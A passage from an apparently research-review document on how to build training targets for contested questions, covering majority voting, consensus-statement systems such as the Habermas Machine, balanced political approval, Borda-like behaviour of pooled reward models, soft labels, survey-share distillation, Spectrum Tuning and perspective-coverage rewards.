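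Voting also needs answers that software can count. CANON works with numbers and multiple-choice letters, which essays lack. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, tried to solve this problem by grouping answers with similar embeddings and returning the most central answer in the largest group. Across three small models, this raised accuracy on maths problems by 10 to 29 points but improved open-ended answers by at most 0.3 points on a ten-point scale.

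On a typical open-ended prompt, almost all of the main model's 64 samples fell into one group. This suggests that voting over a chat model's essays often returns much the same text as taking the first one. However, the prompts included brainstorming and creative writing as well as questions of opinion, and embeddings can place opposing arguments close together.

### When majority answers contradict one another

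Even an accurate survey can produce majority answers that no one could consistently hold together. Suppose three groups of equal size consider three propositions: more money would improve schools, improving schools is a federal responsibility, and the federal government should spend more on schools. Everyone agrees that the third is true if, and only if, the first two are both true.

| Group | More money would improve schools | Improving schools is a federal responsibility | The federal government should spend more |
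|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group's answers are consistent, but taking the majority answer to each question produces an inconsistent set. A student model trained on that set would learn that more money would help, that helping is the federal government's job, and that the federal government should not spend the money, a combination of views that no group holds.

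This problem is known as the *discursive dilemma*. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that no voting procedure can always avoid it while accepting every consistent set of individual opinions, treating everyone equally, and deciding each proposition by the same rule from the votes on that proposition alone.

A developer can take the majority's view on the first two propositions and derive the third, which gives "spend more" but overrides the majority's view on the third. Or the developer can ask only about the third, which gives "do not spend more" but ignores the majority's views on the first two. The opinions are the same in both cases, so the choice of procedure decides what the student learns.

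Training on answer shares does not solve the problem if the student treats each question separately. Each proposition has a two-thirds majority, so a student that answered all three independently in the right proportions would match one of the three groups only 44 percent of the time. It would give the contradictory majority answers 30 percent of the time. To preserve positions that people hold, the training data would have to keep each person's answers together, for example in one conversation that covers all three propositions.

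### Writing a statement that a group can endorse

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write consensus statements for small groups. They recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of four or five, and asked each person to write short opinions on public issues, such as whether to tax unhealthy food. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, fine-tuned on earlier statements that people had rated highly, then wrote 16 candidate statements.

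A reward model read each participant's opinion and predicted how strongly that person would agree with each candidate. To combine the predictions u₁ to uₙ into one score for the group, Bakker and colleagues used a formula from welfare economics:

W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)).

When α is zero, this is the average. As α grows, low scores count for more, until only the least satisfied person matters. For example, if four people would rate one statement 7, 7, 7 and 2 and another 5 each, the first has the higher average, but the second scores higher at the largest values of α. The choice of α made no reliable difference in the experiments, perhaps because the statements with the highest average also did well with the strongest dissenters.

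Participants preferred the best model statement to the best opinion written by another member of their group 65 percent of the time. About half the rounds began with people on both sides of the question. Of those, only 40.8 percent produced a statement that everyone at least "somewhat" agreed with.

Bakker and colleagues also left some participants' opinions out of the model's input without telling them. On a seven-point scale, these participants agreed with the resulting statements 0.47 points less than the others did, but they rated the statements' quality about as highly.

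In one of their examples, participants were asked whether to lower speed limits. Two were mostly satisfied with the current limits, and one wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths. The model wrote that the current limits were appropriate and recommended stricter enforcement and more education about fuel use and pollution. Its statement included a weaker version of the dissenter's reasons, but in support of a position the dissenter had rejected.

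#### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed the idea into the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. The new system predicts how each person would rank the candidate statements and uses those rankings in a simulated election to choose a winner. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

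The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statements to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine is better than an experienced mediator.

In three larger sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first version 64 to 68 percent of the time. Their opinions also moved closer together. The majority's lead over the minority within a group grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. People who only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge.

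To see how the system treated minority opinions, Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to place every opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree". The minority made up 29 percent of a group on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement. After the round of criticism, its weight rose to 0.36. The measure records only where a statement falls between the two sides, so a text that sets out both positions could score the same as one that takes a position halfway between them.

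Although the minority gained influence over the text, participants' own opinions tended to move toward the majority. Among rounds in which people disagreed at the start, the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, and again found high endorsement and growing agreement. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), points out that a developer could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight. It also explains that the newer system uses rankings instead of scores because, with scores, people could gain influence by exaggerating how much they like or dislike a statement.

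Critics have questioned the goal of consensus more than the statistics. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not treat consensus as the purpose of discussion. Participation is also a problem. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) summarises a study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of it. The study did not test the quality of the statements, but if sceptics stay away, the consensus will under-represent them.

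#### From a group's statement to a training target

If its prompts contain people's opinions, a student trained on these statements can learn to write a statement for whichever group it is given. Bakker and colleagues found that a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on data generated by the 70-billion-parameter model did this better than the larger model did with prompting alone. The larger model still did best when it was fully trained.

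If the prompt contains only the question, the student learns one group's compromise as its answer for everyone. A group of five people drawn at random will usually include nobody who holds a view with 3.9 percent support. The round of criticism cannot restore that view, because nobody in the group will argue for it. A developer who wants a general-purpose target would need many groups per question and a way to combine their statements.

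### Equal approval from opposing sides

Stray's proposal does not require people to agree on the issue. He rejects the alternative of training a model to have no effect on people's opinions, because such a model would have to withhold good arguments or even lie to stop people from changing their minds.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, gave the idea a formal definition. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' average approval of a response y. They first discard any response if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Of those that remain, they choose the one with the smallest gap

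|s₁(y) − s₂(y)|.

The first step matters because a useless response that both sides dislike equally would also have a small gap.

The researchers tested this on 20 divisive US policy issues, using 200 prompts based on Reddit posts. For each prompt, they collected default responses from five models. They also had GPT-5.4 write a response for each side and a balanced response that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence on the trade-offs. Each of the 7,434 participants stated their position on an issue and then rated one response. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

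| GPT-5.4's response | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Each side's approval of the balanced response was only about 0.06 lower than its approval of a response written for that side. The balanced response also came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. Equal approval is therefore a consensus about which text is fair, and the text that achieves it is often a multi-view answer. GPT-5.4's default response was further from equal approval, so a developer who used the model as a teacher without special instructions would get a target that liberals liked better.

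The balanced response did worse on some questions than the averages suggest. On abortion, it lost 26 percent of conservatives' approval compared with the conservative response, and on shifting police funding to social services it lost 14 percent of liberals' approval. Stray and colleagues say such losses occur because people object to including the other side at all. One participant wrote that school vouchers have no place and that there is no second side to consider. Equal approval from both sides would not show whether this participant is right and the format has created a false balance.

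The result also depends on how researchers define the sides. Stray and colleagues used one survey question to divide people on each issue, although their definition can handle more than two groups. On education spending, someone who wants the states to pay might be grouped with someone who wants lower spending everywhere. Both could rate a balanced answer poorly for different reasons, and their average approval would not show that the answer had left out a third position. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, object more broadly that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, because it is subjective and because training data and algorithms are biased.

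### How pooled preferences hide disagreement

Developers can also create a consensus target without meaning to. In ordinary preference training, the developer pools all the annotators' choices to train one reward model. A standard reward model predicts that people will prefer answer a to answer b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

and r is the reward. Only the difference in reward matters. If annotators split 50 to 50, the best difference is zero, whether everyone is indifferent or two equal camps each strongly prefer a different answer. The student cannot recover that distinction from the reward.

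With more than two answers, pooling also applies a particular voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that it amounts to a *Borda count*, in which each voter ranks the options and an option gets one point for every option ranked below it. The connection follows from the formula. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, then at the best fit, each answer a satisfies

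Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b),

where the sums run over all the other answers. The right side is the answer's total share of wins, which is proportional to its Borda count. The left side rises with r(a), so the answer with the highest Borda count gets the highest reward.

This answer need not be the majority's first choice. Pew recorded only first choices, so suppose that people rank the four answers to the education question as follows:

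- The 53.8 percent who chose "top priority" rank "important" second, then "lower priority", then "should not be done".
- The 34.0 percent who chose "important" rank "lower priority" second, then "top priority", then "should not be done".
- The 8.2 percent who chose "lower priority" rank "important" second, then "should not be done", then "top priority".
- The 3.9 percent who chose "should not be done" rank "lower priority" second, then "important", then "top priority".

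"Important" then wins 77 percent of its comparisons on average, "top priority" 65 percent, "lower priority" 51 percent and "should not be done" 7 percent. The reward model gives its highest score to "important", although most people put "top priority" first. If people's second choices were different, "top priority" could win. Strong optimisation would make the student give the winning answer almost every time. Neither the developer nor the annotators would have chosen that voting rule.

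Pooled comparisons can also lose information about how strongly people feel. Suppose 55 percent of people would get a satisfaction of 1 from answer A and 0.9 from answer B, while the other 45 percent would get 0 from A and 1 from B. If everyone reliably picks their favourite, A wins, even though average satisfaction would be 0.945 with B, about 1.7 times the 0.55 with A.

Researchers call the worst case of this ratio *distortion*. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analysed it for annotators who choose less consistently when they care less. They found that standard preference training can have at least about twice the distortion of a method that looks for a mix of answers that no other answer beats on average. Because distortion measures average satisfaction, a method with low distortion can still leave a minority with nothing it would accept.

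#### Hidden Consensus

Forced comparisons can hide agreement as well as disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let people in Malaysia accept as many answers as they liked. The researchers based their prompts on Malaysian online discussions and had three language models each answer every prompt. Three of the 20 participants judged the answers to each prompt, marking each answer as acceptable or not and giving a reason. The final dataset covers 107 prompts.

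On 85 prompts, or 79 percent, at least two answers were acceptable to two or more of the three participants. A training method that kept only the most widely accepted answer would have discarded the others. Chua and colleagues give the date of Malaysia's independence as an example. Both "1957" and "1963" can be acceptable, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963.

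Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65 percent. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would have had at least two answers with majority support, close to the observed 79 percent. The observed figure therefore shows that participants accepted answers readily, but it doesn't show that those answers reflected different cultural perspectives.

The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that. For example, on a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a practical answer about company policy. Two also accepted an answer about the tension between the national language and business needs, because it explained something the practical answer did not.

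The study also gives reason to be careful with rankings of answers. When the researchers counted one winner per prompt, answers in position A won 57 times, those in B 36 and those in C 14. But they had majority support on 79, 80 and 73 prompts respectively. The top answers tied on 41 percent of prompts, so part of A's apparent lead could come from how the researchers broke ties. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and their sample is too small to describe Malaysian opinion. Their design is still useful for building targets, because a developer can keep every answer that passes a threshold instead of forcing annotators to name a winner.

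### The case for a single answer

Consistency is one good reason to use a consensus target. If a student model reproduces the public's answer shares, some users will get the answer that education spending should be a top priority and others that it should not happen at all, and a user who asks twice could get both. That may be acceptable in a simulation of public opinion, but it is confusing in an assistant that people consult for advice.

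Critics can also hold a developer to a single answer more easily. The developer can publish the answer and the rule that produced it, and critics can check whether the student gives that answer. Checking a distribution is much harder. A critic would need several hundred responses to the same question to tell reliably whether a student gives an answer 3.9 percent of the time or 2 percent.

Consensus targets can also be easier to build, since one teacher answer per question may be enough, whereas a rare view may take dozens of samples to appear. Some consensus methods take more work, though. CANON uses 32 samples per problem, and the Habermas Machine requires a group of people to write opinions, rank statements and criticise them.

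The strongest reason for using consensus targets is that common ground often exists. Stray and colleagues found a response with an average approval above 0.60 on both sides of each of their 20 issues. Groups also need agreement to act, since a country can adopt only one education budget. A statement of what people agree on can help them act, and it does not have to hide their disagreements. Tessler and colleagues note that a group statement can describe a wide range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair outcome of the discussion even if they still disagree about the issue.

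## Do students learn more from human disagreement than from majority labels?

Researchers have compared majority targets with distributional ones mostly in classification, where a model picks a label instead of writing an answer. Several people label each example, and the developer can train on the majority label or on a *soft label*, which gives the share of people who chose each option. For the Pew education question, the majority label is "top priority" and the soft label is 53.8, 34.0, 8.2 and 3.9 percent.

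With the cross-entropy loss that Jo used, the same students can rank in opposite orders under the two labels. For example, one student might give the four answers in the public's proportions, while another says "top priority" 97 percent of the time and gives each of the other three answers 1 percent of the time.

| Student | Loss with the soft label | Loss with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Public's proportions | 1.03 | 0.62 |
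| 97 percent "top priority" | 2.14 | 0.03 |

The majority and soft labels can also push the same student in opposite directions. Each training step changes an option's raw score in proportion to the option's share in the target minus the student's current probability for it. If a student assigns "top priority" a probability of 0.70, the majority label raises that answer's score (1 − 0.70 = 0.30), while the soft label lowers it (0.538 − 0.70 = −0.16).

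### Training on one vote at a time

A developer who distils from written answers has individual answers and not shares. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, showed that this need not matter. If software draws a label y at the annotators' odds, the expected loss is

E[−log Q(y)] = −Σ P(v) log Q(v),

which is the loss with the soft label.

One experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that many people had labelled, and scored models by cross-entropy against all the annotators' labels, where lower is better. Models trained on majority labels averaged 0.728, those trained on soft labels 0.510, and those trained on a fresh random vote in each pass through the data 0.505. Their accuracy was 85.7, 86.9 and 87.0 percent, respectively.

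However, the random votes have to be redrawn often. Training lasted 200 passes, and the score worsened from 0.503 to 0.669 when each vote was kept for 50 passes, which gave the model only four votes per photograph. A developer who samples one teacher answer per question and trains on it many times should expect a similar decline. The effect may be larger or smaller for opinions, since people who disagree about a photograph are often just unsure what it shows.

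### Classifiers trained on disagreement

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two kinds of label on three datasets: sentence pairs labeled for whether one follows from the other, texts rated for politeness, and ambiguous photographs from CIFAR-10H. They trained a small classifier on top of a fixed embedding model, with ten random seeds for each label type.

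| Dataset | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 51.8 | 55.3 | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 52.0 | 52.0 | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Photographs | 78.5 | 78.1 | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Singh and colleagues report that soft labels reduced the KL divergence from the annotators by 32 percent on average. But their figures for the three datasets give reductions of 13, 16 and 32 percent, which average 20 percent.

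The metric also favours soft labels. KL divergence from the annotators' distribution equals the soft-label training loss minus a constant, so only the soft-label models were trained to minimise what the test measured. Accuracy is a harder test for soft labels because it counts only a model's top guess. By accuracy, soft-label models did better than majority-label models on one dataset and about equally well on the other two.

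Soft labels may sometimes lower accuracy. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) trained models to identify the script of old manuscripts. On transitional pages, soft labels brought the models closer to the spread of expert judgements, but accuracy was almost 20 points lower than with single labels. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.19), but a developer who needs one answer from the student should still check accuracy separately on examples where people disagree.

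#### Stance on controversial topics

None of those datasets contains contested questions in the strict sense. Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Embracing Diversity*, which used news pages that Google and Bing had returned for 57 queries on controversial topics. Three crowd workers labelled each page as for, against or neutral towards a claim, or as not about it. The researchers trained two older language models, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, on 619 pages and tested them on 139.

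When the labels came from humans, training on soft labels raised RoBERTa's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 57.2 to 61.9, and BERT's from 33.8 to 46.8. The test compared predictions with the majority label, so the metric did not favour soft labels. However, the sample was only 139 pages, so RoBERTa's rise in accuracy from 56.1 to 60.4 percent amounts to six more pages classified correctly.

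The gain may not come from disagreement, either. In the paper's example, two votes for "pro" and one for "neutral" become a soft label of 0.6 for "pro", 0.2 for "neutral" and 0.1 for each of the two options that nobody chose. Giving every option some probability can keep a classifier from becoming overconfident, regardless of what the annotators think. The experiment had no control that spread probability this way without using the minority votes. Muscato and colleagues also removed pages on which all three annotators disagreed, where a soft label could add the most information.

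Muscato and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels from three language models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Olmo 7B, which makes it a small case of distillation on controversial topics. Training failed with both kinds of label. Both RoBERTa models and the soft-label BERT all scored 61.76 percent accuracy and 25 percent average recall over four labels, which is what a classifier scores when it gives every page the most common label. The three teachers had agreed unanimously on only 11 percent of pages. Disagreement among teachers helps a student only if it follows some pattern, and with 505 training examples these students apparently learned only which label was most common.

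The soft-label models also looked worse calibrated on human labels. Calibration compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, which here meant how often it matched the majority. A student that assigns 54 percent to "top priority" on the Pew question describes the public accurately, but because it matches the majority every time, it would count as underconfident on this test.

#### The Learning with Disagreements competition

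*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 15 teams predicted how annotators would disagree. The four datasets cover sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. Teams could predict the share of annotators choosing each label, each annotator's label, or both.

The best systems easily beat a baseline that gave every item the same distribution. On sarcasm, the best Wasserstein distance was 0.746, compared with 1.170 for the baseline. But every metric measured agreement with the annotators' shares or individual choices, and the competition included no comparison with the same systems trained on majority labels. One team that tied for first place on irony had trained its system directly on the distance used for scoring. The results show that models can learn patterns of disagreement, but they don't establish whether this works better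 than training on majority labels.

The winners' methods are more useful for building targets. The top three teams predicted each annotator's label first and then added up the predictions. The overall winner included examples of an annotator's past answers in the prompt, which helped a great deal. Adding demographic details made almost no difference, and further training on more than 40 other datasets rich in disagreement helped only on irony. The value of past answers is another reason, besides avoiding contradictions, to keep each person's answers together. However, every annotator in the test was also in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions about new people.

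### Survey shares as targets

Surveys provide soft labels for questions that are much more like contested ones. Jo trained his small Llama model on 70 percent of the OpinionQA questions and kept the rest for validation and testing. The average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 on the test questions afterwards.

Some of this gain came from making the model less confident. Using one higher temperature for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17 without any training. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but this requires already knowing the public's answers. The trained model did nearly as well on unseen questions. Temperature cannot change which option ranks first, so the model must also have learned something about the ranking of the options.

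Jo then trained on one topic at a time and tested on the others. Results improved for nearly every combination, but by uneven amounts. Training on questions about politics or COVID helped most with questions about trust in institutions, and training on questions about technology companies and AI helped most with questions about online dating, social media and other technology in daily life. A developer therefore cannot assume that survey data on one dispute will teach a student how opinions are distributed on an unrelated one.

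Training also had different side effects on Jo's two models. The survey model became less accurate on a multiple-choice general knowledge test. The other model, trained on short answers from *Family Feud*, did better on that test but lost much of its creative ability. It cut off about one story in three and told jokes without the punchline.

#### The closest comparison of targets

No one appears to have published an experiment comparing how the same student performs on contested questions after training on different kinds of target from the same teacher. The closest is in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025), but its targets come from people, not a teacher model.

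Suh and colleagues built SubPOP, a dataset with 3,229 training questions from Pew surveys and the answers of 22 groups, such as Democrats, Protestants and people in the South. Each prompt contains a group and a question, and the student learns to predict what share of the group chose each answer. Suh and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2 7B on different versions of these answers and tested them on about 500 contentious questions from OpinionQA and 133 from the General Social Survey, which is run by an organisation other than Pew. The table shows average Wasserstein distances.

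| Training target | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Most common answer only | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| Single answers in proportion, 50 per question | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| Single answers in proportion, 100 per question | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Exact shares | 0.106 | 0.121 |

For comparison, giving all options equal shares scored 0.178 on OpinionQA, and a fresh sample of the same respondents scored 0.031. Training on the majority label improved the score about 15 percent as much as training on the exact shares did on OpinionQA, and a third as much on the General Social Survey.

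This result needs the same caution as the classifier studies, because Wasserstein distance measures how closely a student matches the share of people choosing each answer. A student that always named the right majority answer would still score badly where opinion was divided. For example, when Suh and colleagues tested Modular Pluralism, the system of community models, it picked the wrong top answer less often than an untrained model (55.6 against 72.7 percent of the time), but its distance from people's answers was 0.285, worse than giving every option an equal share. The comparison of training targets does not include a top-answer score, so it cannot show whether students trained on the majority target were better at picking the most common answer.

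The rows with single answers matter more for distillation. Suh and colleagues argue that exact shares beat single answers by more than rounding can explain, but every gap in the table is smaller than the rounding error they estimate, which is about 0.01 with 50 answers and 0.005 with 100. A model therefore seems to learn nearly as much from many single answers in the right proportions as from the probabilities, as we would expect from the result on random votes. A developer with access only to a teacher's text could still build a distributional target, but would need many more training examples.

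Training can make up for much of a student's poor starting point. The Chat version of Llama 2 began much further from people's answers than the base version, at a distance of 0.308, but reached 0.109 on OpinionQA after training. On the General Social Survey, it was still further away than the base version, at 0.148 compared with 0.121.

Training also helped with groups that were not in the training data. On average, it closed 43 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a fresh human sample for these groups, compared with 47 percent for the groups in the data. The student had apparently learned something about how opinion varies with age or education, not just 22 separate profiles.

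### Going beyond the survey sample

A student model that only repeats survey answers the developer already has adds nothing. Huang, Li and Shao (2025) used such existing answers as the baseline in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*. They drew small samples from five large surveys in Europe, China and elsewhere, and compared each method's estimates for groups in the full survey with the answer shares in the small sample.

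By this standard, ordinary training on shares achieved little. With Qwen3-4B, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.121, compared with 0.135 for the raw sample. With Llama 3 8B, it was 0.139, slightly worse than the raw sample.

Their own method adds a second stage. Suppose the sample includes few young rural women. The method compares all pairs of groups that differ only in where they live to estimate how answers typically shift from town to country. It applies that shift to the predicted answers of young urban women, and trains the student's prediction for young rural women towards the result. Using evidence from larger groups to improve predictions for small ones in this way reduced the distances to 0.106 and 0.113. Huang and colleagues estimate that the method could replace 53 to 69 percent of the survey data needed for the same accuracy.

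The method did not always beat the raw sample. With Llama 3 8B on one European survey, it scored slightly worse (0.139 versus 0.137). It also assumes that each background characteristic has the same effect on opinion regardless of the others, which is often untrue. For example, if religion moved Republicans' and Democrats' views on school vouchers in opposite directions, an average shift would be wrong for both parties.

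#### Correcting the teacher's estimates

Another option, which takes less compute, is to correct a model's answers without changing the model. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, obtained answer shares from 15 models on three surveys, then fitted a regression to predict the human shares from the models' shares. For example, if models tend to give 60 percent to options that 25 percent of people choose, the regression would lower such figures. A developer could correct a teacher's estimates this way before using them as targets.

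The correction raised similarity to people's answers by 16.3 percent on average, and between one and ten known distributions could be enough to fit it. It improved the estimates for some groups and worsened them for others. Most of the improvement was in estimates that had been poor. The correction raised the five main models' average similarity score from 64.0 to 84.6 percent when they answered several times without a group in the prompt, but only from 80.1 to 85.1 percent when they stated percentages.

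The correction appears to have sometimes discarded information in the teacher's estimates. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 corrected results for prompts that named no group were exactly 80.3 percent, across four models. That would happen if the regression gave every option the same share regardless of the model's estimate. Equal shares can be closer to public opinion than a confident wrong answer, but a student trained on them would learn nothing about which views are common.

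### Spectrum Tuning

Survey training teaches one format. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tried to teach the general skill of matching a described distribution. Their training data came from more than 40 sources with varied outputs, including survey answers, personal preferences, poems and draws from random distributions. The method has four steps:

1. Pick a task and write a short description of it, such as answers to a values survey by one person.
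2. Add several examples from that task in random order. Each has an output, and some also have an input such as the survey question.
3. Train a pretrained model to predict the outputs only, not the description or the inputs. In a fifth of cases, leave out the description and do not score the first output.
4. Go through the data once.

If the first question in a sequence is the Pew item, the model has only the description of the person, so its best prediction is the spread of answers among people who fit that description. If the next few answers show that this person opposes most federal programmes, the model can improve its predictions by moving towards "should not be done" on similar questions. The same training rewards a wide spread when the model has little information about the person and a narrower one when it has more. Training on the data only once keeps the model from memorising which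 answer belongs to which sequence.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, on tasks from sources outside the training data. The table shows averages across the three models. The first column of figures is the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target distribution on seven datasets, and the second is the number of different valid answers in 100 attempts at 22 open-ended tasks, with only a description in the prompt.

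| Version | Divergence from target | Different valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.083 | 5.8 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.228 | 11.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 | 36.7 |

Spectrum Tuning improves greatly on instruction-tuned models but only modestly on pretrained ones. In 21 comparisons with pretrained models, its divergence was lower in ten, about the same in ten and higher in one. On GlobalOpinionQA, the dataset closest to contested questions, it reduced divergence from 0.094 to 0.077 for Gemma and from 0.108 to 0.091 for Llama, but made little difference for Qwen. The scores somewhat overstate how well the pretrained models did, because they ignore probability outside the valid options. Pretrained models put about half their probability on valid options, compared with more than 90 percent for models trained with Spectrum Tuning.

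In one control, the researchers trained models on 3,900 sequences of tasks with right answers, using the same format and method, and the divergence from human distributions was 0.111. With 3,900 sequences of varied outputs, it was 0.086. Training on single right answers moved the models further from human distributions than they had been before, while training on the varied outputs kept them about level. The models improved on the pretrained ones only when trained on the full set of 38,800 sequences.

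Starting from an instruction-tuned model worked as well on this measure, with a divergence of 0.069, so assistant training does not permanently remove the ability to match a distribution. On standard tests, models trained with Spectrum Tuning did about as well as the pretrained models and generally worse than the instruction-tuned ones. They also often ignored precise requests, such as to answer in five words. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues suggest that giving the single best chat answer and covering a distribution may conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each.

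### Dated surveys, prose and single users

A survey target records one population's opinions at one date. A student that learned the 2018 Pew shares perfectly would be off by 9 points if "top priority" had since fallen from 54 to 45 percent. Suh and colleagues leave open whether such models can follow changes in opinion. Survey targets are also less reliable for small groups. Fresh samples of the same survey's Muslim respondents, who made up 0.7 percent of one wave, differed from the original answers by 0.089 on average, compared with 0.012 for White respondents. A student that closely fits the Muslim respondents' shares therefore learns a good deal of sampling error.

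Success on multiple-choice questions also may not carry over to prose. Jo asked the survey-trained model open questions about the death penalty and universal healthcare, sampled 100 responses to each, and found no discernible difference from the original model. The training had changed the probabilities of the letters A to D and apparently little else, so a student could match the public on every survey item and still write the same cautious essay each time.

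*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proposes a way to train a model so that its written answers follow a chosen distribution. The developer picks a scale between two opposing positions, such as for and against public spending, and sets the share of answers wanted at each point. One language model identifies the prompts that involve that scale. The student writes several responses to each, and a second model places every response on the scale. Training rewards good answers but penalises the student when the overall spread departs from the target. The paper reports that developers could control the spread without reducing the reward, though this depends on the second model placing responses correctly.

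The method sets one target for all relevant prompts together rather than for each one. This partly answers the objection that a student answering at random in the right proportions serves a single user badly, because the student can answer each question consistently as long as its positions balance across questions. But it could then meet the target by always supporting spending on schools and always opposing spending on roads, so everyone who asked about schools would hear only one side.

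Answering at random in the public's proportions also matches individual users less often than always giving the majority answer. On the Pew question, a student that answers in those proportions will agree with a randomly chosen member of the public 41 percent of the time (the sum of the squared shares), while one that always says "top priority" will agree 54 percent of the time. Agreement is a poor goal for an adviser, but a student that reproduces the public's spread of opinion is not thereby the one most likely to agree with a given person.

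A student model that has learned what share of people hold each view could report those shares to the user instead of sampling one view as its answer. It would still need another source for the reasons behind each view.

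## Can a student learn to set out several views in one answer?

A developer can prompt a model to set out several views, but small models often leave some out even when asked. Two studies have instead trained models to set out several views by default, one using machine-written lists of perspectives and the other using a few hundred answers by expert writers. A third study trained models to reason from several viewpoints before answering.

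### Rewarding a student for covering a list

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic developed OP-GRPO, which rewards a student for covering the perspectives on a reference list. The lists come from ValuePrism, the dataset that *Modular Pluralism* used for scoring. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built ValuePrism for *Value Kaleidoscope* by having GPT-4 name the values, rights and duties that bear on 31,000 everyday situations, such as lying to protect a friend's feelings. It has about 218,000 entries.

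About half the lists repeated a point. Fu and colleagues removed the repetitions, and where this left only three or four perspectives, they had the model Qwen3-14B write more, which people then checked and edited. The share of lists without repetition rose from 48.0 to 90.8 percent.

The training starts with ordinary distillation. Qwen3-14B, the teacher, turns the lists into 16,000 example answers. Each answer has a block with one perspective per sentence, followed by a summary in normal prose. The student first learns this format through supervised fine-tuning. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to each prompt and software scores them. The score depends on the block of perspectives, while the summary is meant for the user.

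#### Matching views one to one

To score an answer, the software matches the student's sentences to the reference perspectives they express. It uses a small embedding model that Fu and colleagues fine-tuned on 15,328 sets of three sentences: a perspective, another sentence making the same point, and one making a different point. The software also masks words that are frequent in the prompt, so that two sentences don't count as similar just because they share a word like "schools" from the question.

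Suppose the question is whether the federal government should spend more on schools, and the reference list has three views: poor children deserve a fairer chance, schooling is a matter for the states, and taxes are already too high. The student writes three sentences, with these invented similarities to the references:

| Student's sentence | Fairer chance | States' role | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
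| Poor districts can't catch up without help | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Federal money gives poorer pupils an equal start | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| States should run their own schools | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.42 |

OP-GRPO first pairs the sentence and reference with the highest similarity in the table, 0.86. It then removes both and looks for the next-highest value. A pair counts only if each is the other's best remaining match and their similarity is at least 0.70. The second pair, on the states' role, has a similarity of 0.78. The remaining sentence and reference have a similarity of only 0.50, so the matching stops with two of three views covered. Matching each sentence to its closest reference would have counted all three sentences as matches, although the first two make the same point.

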